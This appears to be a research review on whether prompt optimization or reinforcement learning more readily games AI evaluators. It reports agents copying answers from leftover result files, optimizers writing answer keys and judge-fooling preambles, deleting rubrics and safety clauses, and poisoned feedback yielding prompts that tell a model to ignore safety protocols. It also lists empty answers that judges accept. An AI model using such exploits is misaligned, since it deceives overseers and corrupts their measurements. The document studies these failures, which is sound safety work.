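Prompts are tiny compared with a model's weights, which leaves them less room to memorize the cases used for scoring. Learning theory turns this into a guarantee. If someone fixes N prompts in advance and scores them on n randomly chosen tasks, then with probability 1 − δ every prompt satisfies

error rate on new tasks ≤ measured error rate + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

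For 20 prompts, 100 tasks and 95% confidence, the last term is √((3.0 + 3.0)/200), or about 0.17, so the winner's error rate on new tasks is at most about 17 points higher than its measured rate. This margin is wider than the 9 points in the earlier example because it allows for unusually bad luck as well as average luck. The bound doesn't strictly apply to GEPA because its later candidates depend on earlier validation scores.

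Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, avoid this problem by counting every prompt that a search could write. This makes N very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^50 possible 50-token prompts, so ln N is about 541, and a margin of 10 points would require roughly 27,000 tasks.

Using a language model to score how natural each prompt is gives a tighter guarantee. The bound then replaces ln N with the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the chosen prompt, so a random string of tokens adds much more to the margin than an ordinary sentence does.

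Akinwande and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers that use a fixed model to match pictures to short descriptions of each category. For handwritten prompts on ImageNet, a standard dataset of labelled images, the bound put the error rate at no more than 32%, and the measured test error was 26%. In a second experiment, on a smaller dataset, they randomly changed some of the training labels and used a search to optimize the prompts. Accuracy fell on the training images as well as the test images, so the prompts could not memorize the false labels. Ordinary neural networks can memorize random labels when researchers train all their weights. The guarantees assume that the image model had never seen the data, which is hard to verify.

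Useful guarantees are harder to get from the small samples that prompt optimizers often use. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, note that the earlier approach gives no useful guarantee below about 1,000 examples. They gave the language model a short description of the task, hate speech detection, before it judged how natural each prompt was, and then searched for the prompt with the best guarantee. The search chose "Is this hate speech?", which had a guaranteed error rate of at most 47% at 90% confidence and an actual error rate of 11% on test data. A longer prompt optimized only for accuracy had a test error of 14%, but its bound was above 100%, so it guaranteed nothing.

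Longer prompts also allow more memorization. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) proved that the number of question-and-answer pairs a model can reliably learn from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, up to a ceiling that depends on the model. Yu and colleagues found that the number of examples needed for a prompt to generalize also grows roughly in proportion to its length. A page-long prompt evolved on a few dozen tasks therefore has no strong theoretical protection against overfitting, and evolved harnesses sometimes overfit.

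Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would not rule out reward hacking, because the same evaluator scores the old and new tasks. The guarantee is tightest for exploits that fit into a short, natural sentence. For example, an instruction to begin each reason with a statement of compliance takes about ten tokens, so the theory predicts that it will fool the judge about as often on new contracts as on old ones.

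### An answer key that earned nothing

A prompt optimizer can also memorize a lot without benefiting from it. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA to improve an agent that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. The agent had one prompt for planning and writing and another for searching. Most of the score depended on whether each cited source existed in the collection, was relevant and supported the claim. A wrong answer reduced the whole score to zero.

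GPT-5.4 ran the agent and GPT-5.5 proposed the edits. The search used 24 training questions, 24 validation questions and a budget of 240 rollouts. The researchers then tested the result on 500 questions about topics that appeared in neither set.

Nearly half of the winning text was an answer key, which listed training questions with their answers and source addresses. But the key did not seem to raise the score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the optimized prompts scored 0.090 higher than the originals on the 24 training questions and 0.079 higher on unseen topics. The share of correct answers to the training questions did not change. On new questions about the training topics, the gain was 0.071 where the key covered the topic and 0.154 where it did not. Some entries in the key were wrong.

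Lumer and colleagues repeated the optimization twice with different random seeds. All three runs produced clear gains on unseen topics, with a mean of 0.107, but the validation scores exaggerated them by very different amounts:

| Run | Gain on validation questions | Gain on unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

They attribute the difference mainly to luck, because the winner was chosen using a noisy judge and 24 questions. A rough calculation supports this. Scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 0.29, so an average over 24 questions has a standard error of about 0.06. If the seven candidates in the first run were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.08 too high on average. The actual winner scored 0.093 higher on validation than on unseen topics.

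The gains that transferred seem to have come from ordinary instructions, such as putting the answer first, attaching one claim to each citation, and checking that the cited page supports it. When the researchers deleted the answer key and kept these rules, the prompts retained 57% of the improvement on 100 unseen questions. The sample was too small to confirm either the gain from the rules alone or any contribution from the deleted text. A judge from a different company also preferred the optimized agent's reports on 12 questions, so the improvement was probably not specific to the original judges.

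This is a real example of prompt search producing an attempt at gaming that did not help. However, the agent already answered 92% of the training questions correctly, so an answer key could add little. A key could help much more if the answers were hard to find and the score depended only on them. The evidence that this key was useless is also indirect, since the researchers did not delete it and retest the prompts on the training questions.

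The proposer started writing the key in the first edit that GEPA accepted, so the search easily reached this form of gaming, but the scoring didn't reward it. The real gains seem to have depended on written feedback, which Lumer and colleagues varied in a further experiment with the same rollout budget. The average gain on 120 unseen questions was 0.075 when the feedback had separate comments on each part of the score, but the optimized prompts scored 0.021 lower than the originals when it gave only the total. Each average comes from only two runs.

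### Written rules under reinforcement learning

The last part of the argument directly compares prompt search with training. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to argue for conviction in criminal trials taken from historical London court records. Another model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict after each of three messages. The reward depended almost entirely on how far this probability rose. The model acting as prosecutor was supposed to use only the evidence provided, which made invented claims easier to identify.

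Training made the models much better at convincing the juror. When the juror began at a 10% chance of conviction, the 4-billion-parameter model raised that chance by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after 100 training steps. But invented claims also rose, from about one per game to more than six. The models also put more pressure on the juror, for instance by urging it directly to change its belief.

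Wei and colleagues then added guidance defining 31 acceptable and 11 unacceptable strategies to the prompt. Before training, this reduced the number of unacceptable strategies per game by 6.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.8% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The effect faded as training continued. The models' written reasoning identified the strategies that the guidance prohibited, but their messages still used them.

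Other remedies lasted longer. Models fine-tuned on clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini before reinforcement learning behaved somewhat better after it, although much of that benefit faded too. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unacceptable strategy worked best. It reduced the number of unacceptable strategies by 57% and 55% over 200 steps, but also made the models somewhat less persuasive.

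This is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model past written rules, at least when the rules have only a modest effect to begin with. It is weaker evidence that prompt search is mild, because the researchers wrote the guidance to restrain the model, and no optimizer revised it to win more convictions. A prompt optimizer working for the same reward could remove the guidance, much as the one in Wahi's field report deleted the tax rules when they lowered its score.

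## The view that a few text edits are enough

A short search is a weakness only if exploits are hard to find. If one sentence can describe a flaw in the evaluator, the proposer needs to write it only once for the prompt to apply the exploit to every input. Three other points support this view: proposers often read the evaluator's comments, so they need to guess less; a production system has already gamed its scores this way; and removing a safety instruction takes a single edit.

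### Flaws that fit in one sentence

Some judge models give credit to answers that contain nothing. After the collapsed training run described earlier, Zhao and colleagues submitted ten empty answers, including a blank space, a colon and the phrase "Thought process:", to a dozen judges that could see the correct answer. On questions from many subjects, LLaMA3-70B accepted "Thought process:" 73% of the time, GPT-4o 29% and Claude 4 0.5%. General-Verifier, a model built to check answers, accepted a blank space on 67% of problems from MATH, a standard mathematics benchmark. In 2024, researchers had already obtained high scores on popular automatic benchmarks with a "null model", which gives the same reply to every question.

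Newer judges can have similar flaws. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested 14 kinds of empty answer on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B, a judge released in 2026, rejected nearly all of them but accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B, released the same year, accepted each kind on at most 1.5% of problems.

A flaw like the brace can be described in a few words, but reinforcement learning may still miss it. Before training, the small model in Lyu and colleagues' study produced one of the 14 kinds of empty answer in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Each training step used 256 responses, so even a judge that accepted every empty answer would have rewarded one only about once every 36 steps. In three control runs of 300 steps, no exploit became established. Reinforcement learning amplified the exploits only after the researchers added them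 to the model's fine-tuning data, and only on hard problems.

A prompt optimizer could make a single opening brace a common answer immediately by adding an instruction to give it. On problems that the model solved about 17% of the time, the pass rate might rise to around 85%, and a comparison on even a few dozen tasks would favour the new prompt. Lyu and colleagues did not test this, though. Nothing about a mathematics problem suggests a brace, so the proposer would have to find it through feedback or luck.

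An exploit that replaces the answer raises the score only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's honest work. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the judge accepted a fake system notice 30% of the time and the model's ordinary outputs 26% of the time, and the notice never spread. On easy problems, which the model solved 76% of the time, the brace would add less than 10 points. A stock preamble avoids this tradeoff because the real answer still follows it.

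Ordinary prompt optimizers do write exploits this simple. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) optimized 148 difficult writing instructions for up to 15 rounds each, and a program checked whether the responses met constraints such as a minimum number of sentences. TextGrad, a widely used optimizer that revises prompts in response to written criticism, changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65" in one prompt. It also banned words that the original instructions allowed. The researchers' own method, PrefPO, learns from comparisons between pairs of outputs. A GPT-4.1 judge flagged this kind of gaming in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. The judge also flagged 13% of the original prompts, so the true rates are probably lower.

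The gaming that Singhal and colleagues describe is common but mild. A response with 65 sentences still satisfies the original request, and TextGrad's success rate was only about two points higher than PrefPO's.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes a more serious case from 2024. Samvelyan and colleagues built an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, using a reward model to estimate the probability that each response was unsafe. The search also found prompts that led the reward model to label safe responses as unsafe, and prioritized them as successes. The team switched to a judge that compares responses with each other, which was harder to fool. The search produced attacks rather than instructions for a working system, but it shows that a search over text alone can find a reward model's errors.

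### What the proposer reads

A proposer doesn't need to guess as much about a flaw if the evaluator's comments reveal it. GEPA's proposer reads such comments after every batch. Agrawal and colleagues note that the comments may include the internal workings of the reward function, and treat the comments as a valuable source of information.

Suppose a medical rubric requires an answer to name a drug's side effects and explain what to do about them, but the judge gives credit for either half, as the training judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study often did. When the judge reports that a failed answer omitted side effects, the proposer adds an instruction to mention them in every answer. This instruction improves the answers if they then name the right side effects, but it works as an exploit if they mention side effects only vaguely and still get credit. An edit written only to fix a failure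 can therefore turn out to be an exploit.

Feedback about a check can change prompts a great deal. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) used GEPA, TextGrad and MIPROv2 to improve prompts for answering questions. The prompts required each answer to be a single JSON object (a structured format that programs can read) with nothing around it. In one set of runs, the optimizers received only the accuracy score. In another, any output that broke a stated requirement scored zero, and the feedback to the proposer identified the broken requirement.

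On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, GEPA's share of outputs in the exact format rose from 19% in the first set of runs to 74% in the second. TextGrad's rose from 64% to 78%. MIPROv2's proposer received the same messages, but its search returned the original prompt every time. Because the penalty and the messages were introduced together, these results don't show how much each contributed.

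Safeguards can leak information too. In Wahi's production system, a second language model reviews each proposed edit before it takes effect. If the reviewer rejects the edit, the proposer uses the objections to revise it, up to three times, with earlier objections still in view. Wahi concedes that an edit accepted on the third attempt may have improved, or may only have become more likely to pass review.

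None of this shows that written feedback leads to more gaming than a bare score would, and the same comments also help with the task. In Lumer and colleagues' experiment, detailed comments produced real gains and a single total score did not, so a developer who withheld comments to prevent gaming would probably lose much of the benefit of the search.

### Exploits in a production system

Wahi's field report is the most direct evidence that a few edits can be enough in practice. The system worked on ten test suites, nine for contracts and compliance and one for code quality. It made roughly five rounds of edits per run, about fifty in all, and this was enough to produce the stock preamble.

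In another case, agents with file access did early runs in folders that still held the results of previous evaluations. They listed the folder, opened a results file, found the expected answer to the current case and copied it. These runs passed all 47 cases in a contract suite. With the files cleared and the agents' tools removed, the pass rate was 68.1%. Agents also copied answers on five other suites, where they scored 100%, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% in the clean runs.

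One of the 47 cases revealed the copying. Its expected answer mistakenly listed a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation, which no honest reading of the contract would produce. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an audit.

The answer-key case is weaker evidence about prompt search than it appears, because the agents found the files during the test and no prompt edit was involved. An optimizer could write such an exploit into a prompt, and Wahi's automatic checks rejected three edits with instructions to read files or run commands. The 32-point gap may also overstate the effect of the gaming, since the clean runs removed the agents' tools as well as the answers. In one tool-free baseline, four cases initially timed out because the prompt still included an instruction to open a reference file.

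A single edit did more damage in an early prototype that tuned the judge of code quality. The proposer replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped producing ratings that the scoring program could read, so the program defaulted to 3 out of 5 for everything. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the search kept the edit.

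The four cases divide evenly between weak and strong Goodhart effects:

| Case | What changed | Proxy score | True quality | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock preamble | Prompt | Pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% | Precision did not change | Weak |
| Exposed answer key | Agent's behaviour during the test | 100%, against 68.1% in a clean run | No sign of improvement | Weak |
| Deleted tax rules | Prompt | Rose (no figures) | Fell (no figures) | Strong |
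| Deleted rubric | Judge's prompt | Error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 | Judge gave no usable ratings | Strong |

Both strong effects came from ordinary faults, one from a wrong label and the other from a careless default in the scoring program. Fixing those faults would remove the incentive. But the rubric case shows that one bad edit is enough to produce a strong effect if the scoring rewards it, even without a long search.

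The evidence is limited because Wahi is the only author, the system is private, and every model in it came from one family. The field report also includes no reinforcement learning run for comparison. Wahi's later theoretical paper treats the preamble and the deleted tax rules as evidence of exploitation and regression, not as a controlled estimate of how quality changes as optimization continues. The field report is also inconsistent about the deleted rubric. It lists the deletion among 13 edits that automatic checks rejected or reversed, but elsewhere says the search kept the prompt and only a human audit caught the problem.

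Most of those 13 rejections did not involve gaming. Six of the rejected edits lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. On the largest suite, with 100 cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out ones, and no check flagged a problem. Wahi did not look for failures systematically, so these numbers cannot show how often prompt search games a score.

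Better isolation can prevent exploits that rely on the answer key. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reviewers of 2,912 trials with 14 models found exploit attempts in 38, or 1.3%. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. Eight attempts of other kinds did earn some credit, but removing their scores lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points. But these trials had no optimizer rewriting the agents' instructions after each score. Isolation also would not stop a stock preamble, which reaches the judge as part of a normal answer.

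### Deleting a safety clause

The deleted tax rules suggest what could happen to a safety instruction. Suppose an agent passes 60% of tasks with a clause that tells it to refuse risky requests and 62% without it, and nothing in the score reflects the harm that the clause prevents. A search tests each version once, on its own set of 100 tasks. The standard error of the difference is

√((0.60 × 0.40 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 100) ≈ 6.9 percentage points

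The true difference of 2 points is only 0.29 standard errors, so the version without the clause scores higher about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the clause had no effect on the score. If both versions are tested on the same 100 tasks and their results differ on 20 of them, the 61% rises to about 67%. To reach 95% with separate tasks, the search would need about 3,200 tasks per version. Selection alone therefore puts little pressure on the clause, and none until some candidate lacks it.

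A proposer that reads about individual failures can act much faster. If the clause causes two failures in every 100 tasks, a batch of ten tasks has an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and 20 such batches have a 98% chance. The proposer might attribute a refused request to the clause and delete it in one step. GEPA's comparison with the parent prompt then favours the deletion, since the batch includes a task that failed because of the clause.

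Defenders of prompt search can reply that the proposer may decline to remove the clause. Han and Kim's runs come closest to testing this. Besides specifying the format, the original prompts told the model to cite its sources, keep answers short and reply "UNANSWERABLE" when the documents did not contain the answer. The accuracy score measured none of these. Every question used for optimization had an answer, so abstaining could only lose points. The key phrase of each requirement nevertheless survived in 61 of 63 cases.

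The behaviour mostly persisted as well, although the first results suggested otherwise. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points, but the rate of invalid citations also rose, by 11 to 42 points. Han and Kim traced nearly all of the new violations to truncated responses. The optimized prompts led the model to reason before writing the JSON object, so with a limit of 200 tokens, 14% to 47% of responses ended before any answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, this problem disappeared, and the model abstained on 88% to 90% of unanswerable questions, about as often as with the original prompt.

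These results are reassuring, but each run explored only 1 to 10 prompts and none of the requirements concerned safety. They also show that an instruction can lose its effect even when it remains in the prompt. The optimized prompts still told the model to output only a JSON object, but the model often wrote its reasoning first, even with the longer limit.

Wahi describes a similar effect. The instruction to open a reference file had caused the four cases to time out. Adding an exception below the instruction fixed two of them. Nearly the same exception, placed above the instruction and marked as taking priority, fixed all four. An optimizer could neutralize a safety clause in the same way without deleting any of it.

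Anyone who compares the old and new prompts can see a deletion, but someone has to make the comparison. Wahi's automatic checks normally reject a patch with more than two instruction edits, a limit that would not stop the deletion of one clause. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) names the removal of safety restrictions as a risk of letting an agent rewrite its own harness. The system it describes keeps its safeguards in parts that the agent cannot modify. This is more dependable than review because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing a missing line.

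### When the feedback is poisoned

Whether a proposer preserves safety also depends on what the feedback rewards. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested this by attacking prompt optimizers, mainly TextGrad. GPT-4.1 both wrote the prompts and answered the queries, starting from a one-line prompt that described it as a helpful assistant. It had 50 rounds to improve its score on batches of ten queries, and in most runs every query was a harmful request.

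The researchers tested the resulting prompts on 300 other harmful requests and recorded the highest rate of harmful answers that any of the 50 prompts produced:

| Queries and feedback | Harmful answers at the start | Highest rate during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries, scored for helpfulness | 7% | 5% |
| Harmful queries, scored for correctness | 8% | 27% |
| Harmful queries containing fake ratings, scored for helpfulness | 7% | 30% |
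| Harmful queries, with a harmfulness score presented as helpfulness | 7% | 54% |

Harmful queries alone did not make the model less safe. Even the worst of the 50 prompts produced fewer harmful answers than the original prompt. After the first batch, the proposer added instructions to put safety first, although its only stated goal was helpfulness. This supports the reply that a proposer may resist an unsafe edit.

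The feedback channel mattered most. When the optimizer received a harmfulness score labelled as helpfulness, it wrote prompts that told the model to ignore its internal safety protocols. A second optimizer, Trace, reached almost the same peak, at 53%. Luck cannot explain these results, because taking the highest of 50 measurements would add only about 3 points if the true rate had stayed at 7%.

An attacker can exploit this channel without controlling the score. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues added fake high scores to the text of queries likely to produce harmful answers, and the optimizer treated the scores as real feedback. When they clearly marked where each query began and ended, the peak fell from 30% to 15%. The attack was also weaker when only a tenth of the queries were harmful, peaking at 18%.

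Most of these runs involved deliberate sabotage, so they show how far feedback can push a prompt, but not how often an ordinary search becomes unsafe. The run scored for correctness is closer to normal use because nobody tampered with the score, though it had little to do with safety. The average correctness score rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.55, while the rate of harmful answers more than tripled at its peak. If safety is part of true quality, this looks like a strong Goodhart effect, although few real systems would receive only harmful requests. The original prompt also had no safety clause, so the experiment did not test whether a proposer would delete one.

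## The view that neither method is more dangerous in general

People who call prompt search weak and people who call it dangerous often have different evaluators in mind. Limits on what a prompt can elicit give little protection if a judge overrates something the model already does often, but a short search may never find a flaw that concerns behaviour the model almost never produces. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi argues that either method can therefore be the more dangerous one.

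The paper builds on Wang and colleagues' view that every evaluator leaves something out. It compares training the weights, selecting among sampled outputs, and rewriting prompts.

### Policy classes, budgets and the proxy gap

A policy assigns a probability to every possible output for each input, so the same model with a different prompt is a different policy. Wahi describes each method by its policy class, meaning all the policies it could produce within a stated budget. For training, the budget is data, computing power and perhaps a KL limit, and the class contains the policies that different weights produce. For selection, the class contains best-of-n for every n up to a maximum. For prompt search, it contains the model's behaviour under every prompt up to a maximum length. A policy can belong to a class even if no practical search would find it.

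The proxy gap measures how much an evaluator overrates a policy:

proxy gap = average proxy score − average true quality

If a judge gives answers an average score of 0.80 and their true average score is 0.60, the gap is 0.20. (Wang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order.) Both scores must be on the same scale. A gap alone is not evidence of gaming, because the judge may overrate every answer equally, so Wahi suggests also reporting how much the gap has grown since optimization began.

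### What distance can guarantee

Wahi's first proposition concerns how far a method can move a model from its original behaviour. Let d be the KL divergence from the original policy, averaged over inputs. Suppose that no policy at distance d has a gap larger than some ceiling ε(d), and that this ceiling never falls as d grows. If every policy in a class lies within distance D, then

largest gap in the class ≤ ε(D)

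The proof is short: each policy's gap is at most ε(d), which is at most ε(D) because d is at most D. The hard part is establishing the assumed ceiling for a real judge. The result also gives only an upper limit. A method with a higher limit may never come close to it, so comparing limits does not rank the methods.

There is a more concrete version for evaluators whose errors are bounded. Let M be the width of the range of errors, from the largest underrating to the largest overrating. Then

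change in gap ≤ M × √(d / 2)

The gap is the average error, so it changes only when probability moves between outputs with different errors. Moving a share s of the probability changes the average by at most M × s, and by Pinsker's inequality, s is at most √(d/2).

Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 1, never underrates one, and overrates some by as much as 1, so M is 1. A prompt edit shifts the model's outputs by only 0.02 nats. The gap can then grow by at most √0.01, or 0.10. If the proxy score rose by 0.15, at least 0.05 of the rise must be real improvement.

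At 0.5 nats the inequality already allows the average error to change by 0.50M, and at 2 nats it allows a change of M. The average error can never change by more than M, so the inequality gives no information beyond 2 nats. The upper bound on KL for best-of-20 is already about 2 nats, and the earlier hypothetical instruction that made a one-in-a-million behaviour common moved the model by about 12 nats. The guarantee is useful for small adjustments, but developers usually hope for larger ones from a prompt search.

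If a reward model's errors are unbounded, even a small KL distance offers no protection. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred takes only about 0.08 nats. If a reward model with no maximum score overrates that output by 1,000 points, the average gap grows by 10. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses reward models with heavy-tailed errors, where extreme overratings are rare but still common enough to matter. A policy can then produce overrated outputs less often but choose ones that are overrated by more, which raises its average score without increasing KL. Judges that mark answers pass or fail, or from 1 to 10, cannot make errors of this size.

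### When one class contains another

The second proposition is that if class B contains every policy in class A, then B's largest gap is at least as large as A's. This is true because every policy that counts toward A's maximum also counts toward B's.

This seems to support the view that training is more dangerous, because weights are far more flexible than prompts, but the argument also requires showing that training can produce the same policies as prompting. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* that changes to a model's weights can exactly reproduce the effect of a prompt. They tested this on Gemma 3, an open model from Google, by removing the prompt, changing the weights to compensate, and comparing the text that the two versions generated. The outputs matched almost perfectly, but the researchers had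 to recompute the weight changes for every token.

A trained model uses the same weights for every token. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) averages token-by-token weight changes over a set of examples to get a single reusable change, which only approximates the effect of the prompt. Neither paper shows that one fixed set of weights can match a given prompt on every input. A developer who may change both the weights and the prompt can still do everything that changing the prompt alone can do, since leaving the weights alone is one of the options.

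Even where one class contains the other, this ranks only their worst cases. A search through the larger class may miss a severe exploit that a proposer with good feedback finds in the smaller one within a few rounds.

### A long move away from the flaw

Wahi uses a small example to show that distance alone cannot rank two methods. A model has three possible outputs, all worthless and each with probability 1/3. The judge wrongly gives the second output a score of 1 and correctly gives the others 0, so the gap is the probability of the second output.

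One method can either leave the model unchanged or change its three output probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15%. A second method can either leave it unchanged or change them to 33.3%, 40% and 26.7%. The first method's change has a KL of 0.280 nats, about twenty times the second's 0.013. But the second method has the larger maximum gap, 0.4 compared with 1/3, because its change makes the overrated output more likely. The first method's change makes that output less likely, so its gap is largest when it leaves the model unchanged.

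True quality is zero throughout this example, so nothing gets worse. The example is about how much the judge can overrate a policy, not the damage that follows.

### A rare flaw and a common flaw

In a second example, which does include damage, the model has five possible outputs and two judges score them. One judge overrates outputs that are rare at the start, and the other overrates the most common output.

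| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Score from the judge with a rare flaw | Score from the judge with a common flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Average true quality starts at 0.3085. Wahi then optimizes the five probabilities in three ways. The stand-in for training multiplies each output's probability by exp(λ × score) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, with λ rising from 0 to 20. This can favour any output that scores well. It is a reasonable idealization because *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) derives the same form for the theoretical optimum of GRPO.

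The stand-in for a prompt is much more restricted. It multiplies the probabilities by exp(t × f), where f is fixed at −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for outputs a to e, and t ranges only from −2 to 2. Raising t shifts the model toward e, and lowering it shifts the model toward a. The search picks the t with the best proxy score. Selection is ordinary best-of-n, with n up to 4,096.

| Method | True quality with the rare flaw | True quality with the common flaw |
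|---|---|---|
| Training stand-in | Peaks at 0.666, ends at 0.398 | Ends at 0.095 |
| Best-of-n | Peaks at 0.680, ends at 0.100 | Ends near 0 |
| Prompt stand-in | Ends at 0.603 | Ends at 0.042 |

With the rare flaw, all three methods first move probability from the worthless output a to better ones. Best-of-n then returns e almost every time, and training also moves too much probability to e. The prompt keeps most of the improvement because it cannot concentrate probability on e within its budget.

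With the common flaw, the prompt turns the dial the other way, which raises the share of output a from 50% to 92% and lowers true quality by 86%. The prompted model does worse than the training stand-in, which can also favour the good output c because the judge scores c at 0.85. Turning the dial toward a moves the prompted model away from c, so the restriction that protected it from the rare flaw now makes the result worse.

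The prompt does more damage in the case where it moves the model less. Wahi's probabilities imply that it moves the model by 1.22 nats when the flaw is rare and by only 0.44 nats when the flaw is common. The gap grows by 0.20 in the rare case, well below the inequality's limit of 0.78, and by 0.39 in the common case, close to the limit of 0.44.

### Why an edit limit is not a KL limit

A developer who wants to restrain a prompt search would probably limit the prompt's text, for example by capping its length or the number of edits per round. Wahi calls these artifact constraints and contrasts them with behavioural constraints, which limit how much the outputs change. The guarantees above require a behavioural constraint.

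Adding a very short string to a prompt can make an unlikely output likely. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) searched for short strings that would change a model's next token. Strings of at most ten tokens could make the model produce the token that came next in a Wikipedia passage more than 97% of the time. With at most four tokens, some of the least likely next tokens became the most likely. These results cover single tokens rather than whole answers, but they show that the effect of a few added words isn't always small.

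The effect also depends on the model. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compared how much each model's answers varied in wording across the same 20 system prompts. On a scale where 0 means identical answers, the variation was 0.683 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.493 for SmolLM2-1.7B. The same length limit would therefore permit different amounts of change in different models.

Edit limits also have loopholes. One edit can replace a large block of text, and a limit per round allows large changes to build up over many rounds. If a system also samples several answers under the new prompt and returns the one with the highest score, the best-of-n bound applies to the distance from the model with the new prompt, not the one with the original prompt. KL distances don't simply add up, so a developer cannot combine two separate limits into a limit on the whole system.

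Wahi still recommends limits on text because they reduce how much evaluation material can end up in a prompt and make edits easier to review. The paper suggests tracking total length, added examples and cumulative change, and measuring how far behaviour drifts on a separate set of inputs. Computing KL divergence directly is often impossible with commercial models because their providers may not reveal the necessary probabilities.

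### How much the examples establish

The paper reports no new experiments with language models, and Wahi chose all the numbers in the examples. One such example is enough to refute a claim that one method is always more dangerous, but the examples do not show how often the ranking reverses in practice. Every statement in the paper would still be true if training were more dangerous with nine out of ten real evaluators.

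The prompt stand-in is especially doubtful because it varies only one parameter, t, while real prompts can change a model in many directions at once. Its good result with the rare flaw also depends on t being capped at 2. If t could reach 4, the search would raise it to 4, and true quality would end at 0.398, the same as for the training stand-in. The example shows that a tight limit on behaviour can help, but it gives no reason to think that real prompts have one.

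The training stand-in is idealized in a different way, because it goes straight to the optimum for each λ. Actual training has to produce an overrated output before it can reinforce it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model that scoring errors barely affect training if they are on outputs that are improbable enough at the start. This holds even if training uses exact averages instead of random samples. But the proof covers a fixed length of training, and the starting probability it requires shrinks exponentially as that length grows.

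Their theory also suggests that a larger scoring error is not always worse. If a model often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives an excellent one, training can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. A judge that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score can speed up real improvement.

Experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect show how long rarity can delay an exploit. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters to write stories about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded a particular word. They repeated this with words of different starting frequencies:

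| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word at the start | Training steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100 and rising) |

The rarest output in Wahi's example starts at 0.5%, about as common as "ocean", so training would probably reach it quickly. The empty answers that never took hold in Lyu and colleagues' control runs were far rarer. Ordinary training can therefore easily reach some flaws that are rare in Wahi's sense.

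### Finding the flaws in advance

Knowing that the risk depends on the evaluator's flaws helps a developer only if the developer can find those flaws. Lyu and colleagues' main result suggests that this is partly possible for training. They first measured how often the starting model produced each kind of empty answer and how often the judge accepted it, and they called the product of these two rates its exposure. In their main experiments, training exploited some kind of empty answer in 12 runs, and the first kind exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first kind in only 6 of those runs.

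A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. Of two closely related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge happened to accept the particular empty answers the model was likely to produce.

This success is limited because the researchers had planted the patterns themselves and exposure predicted only the first exploit. In several runs, that exploit was later replaced by a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

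Timing is also harder to predict. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. Models that gamed the tests more often at the start did not always reach a 50% exploit rate sooner. The order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate all affected the timing. A simulator that learned these effects from ten runs of a smaller model predicted the typical start of widespread gaming with an error of 11.3%.

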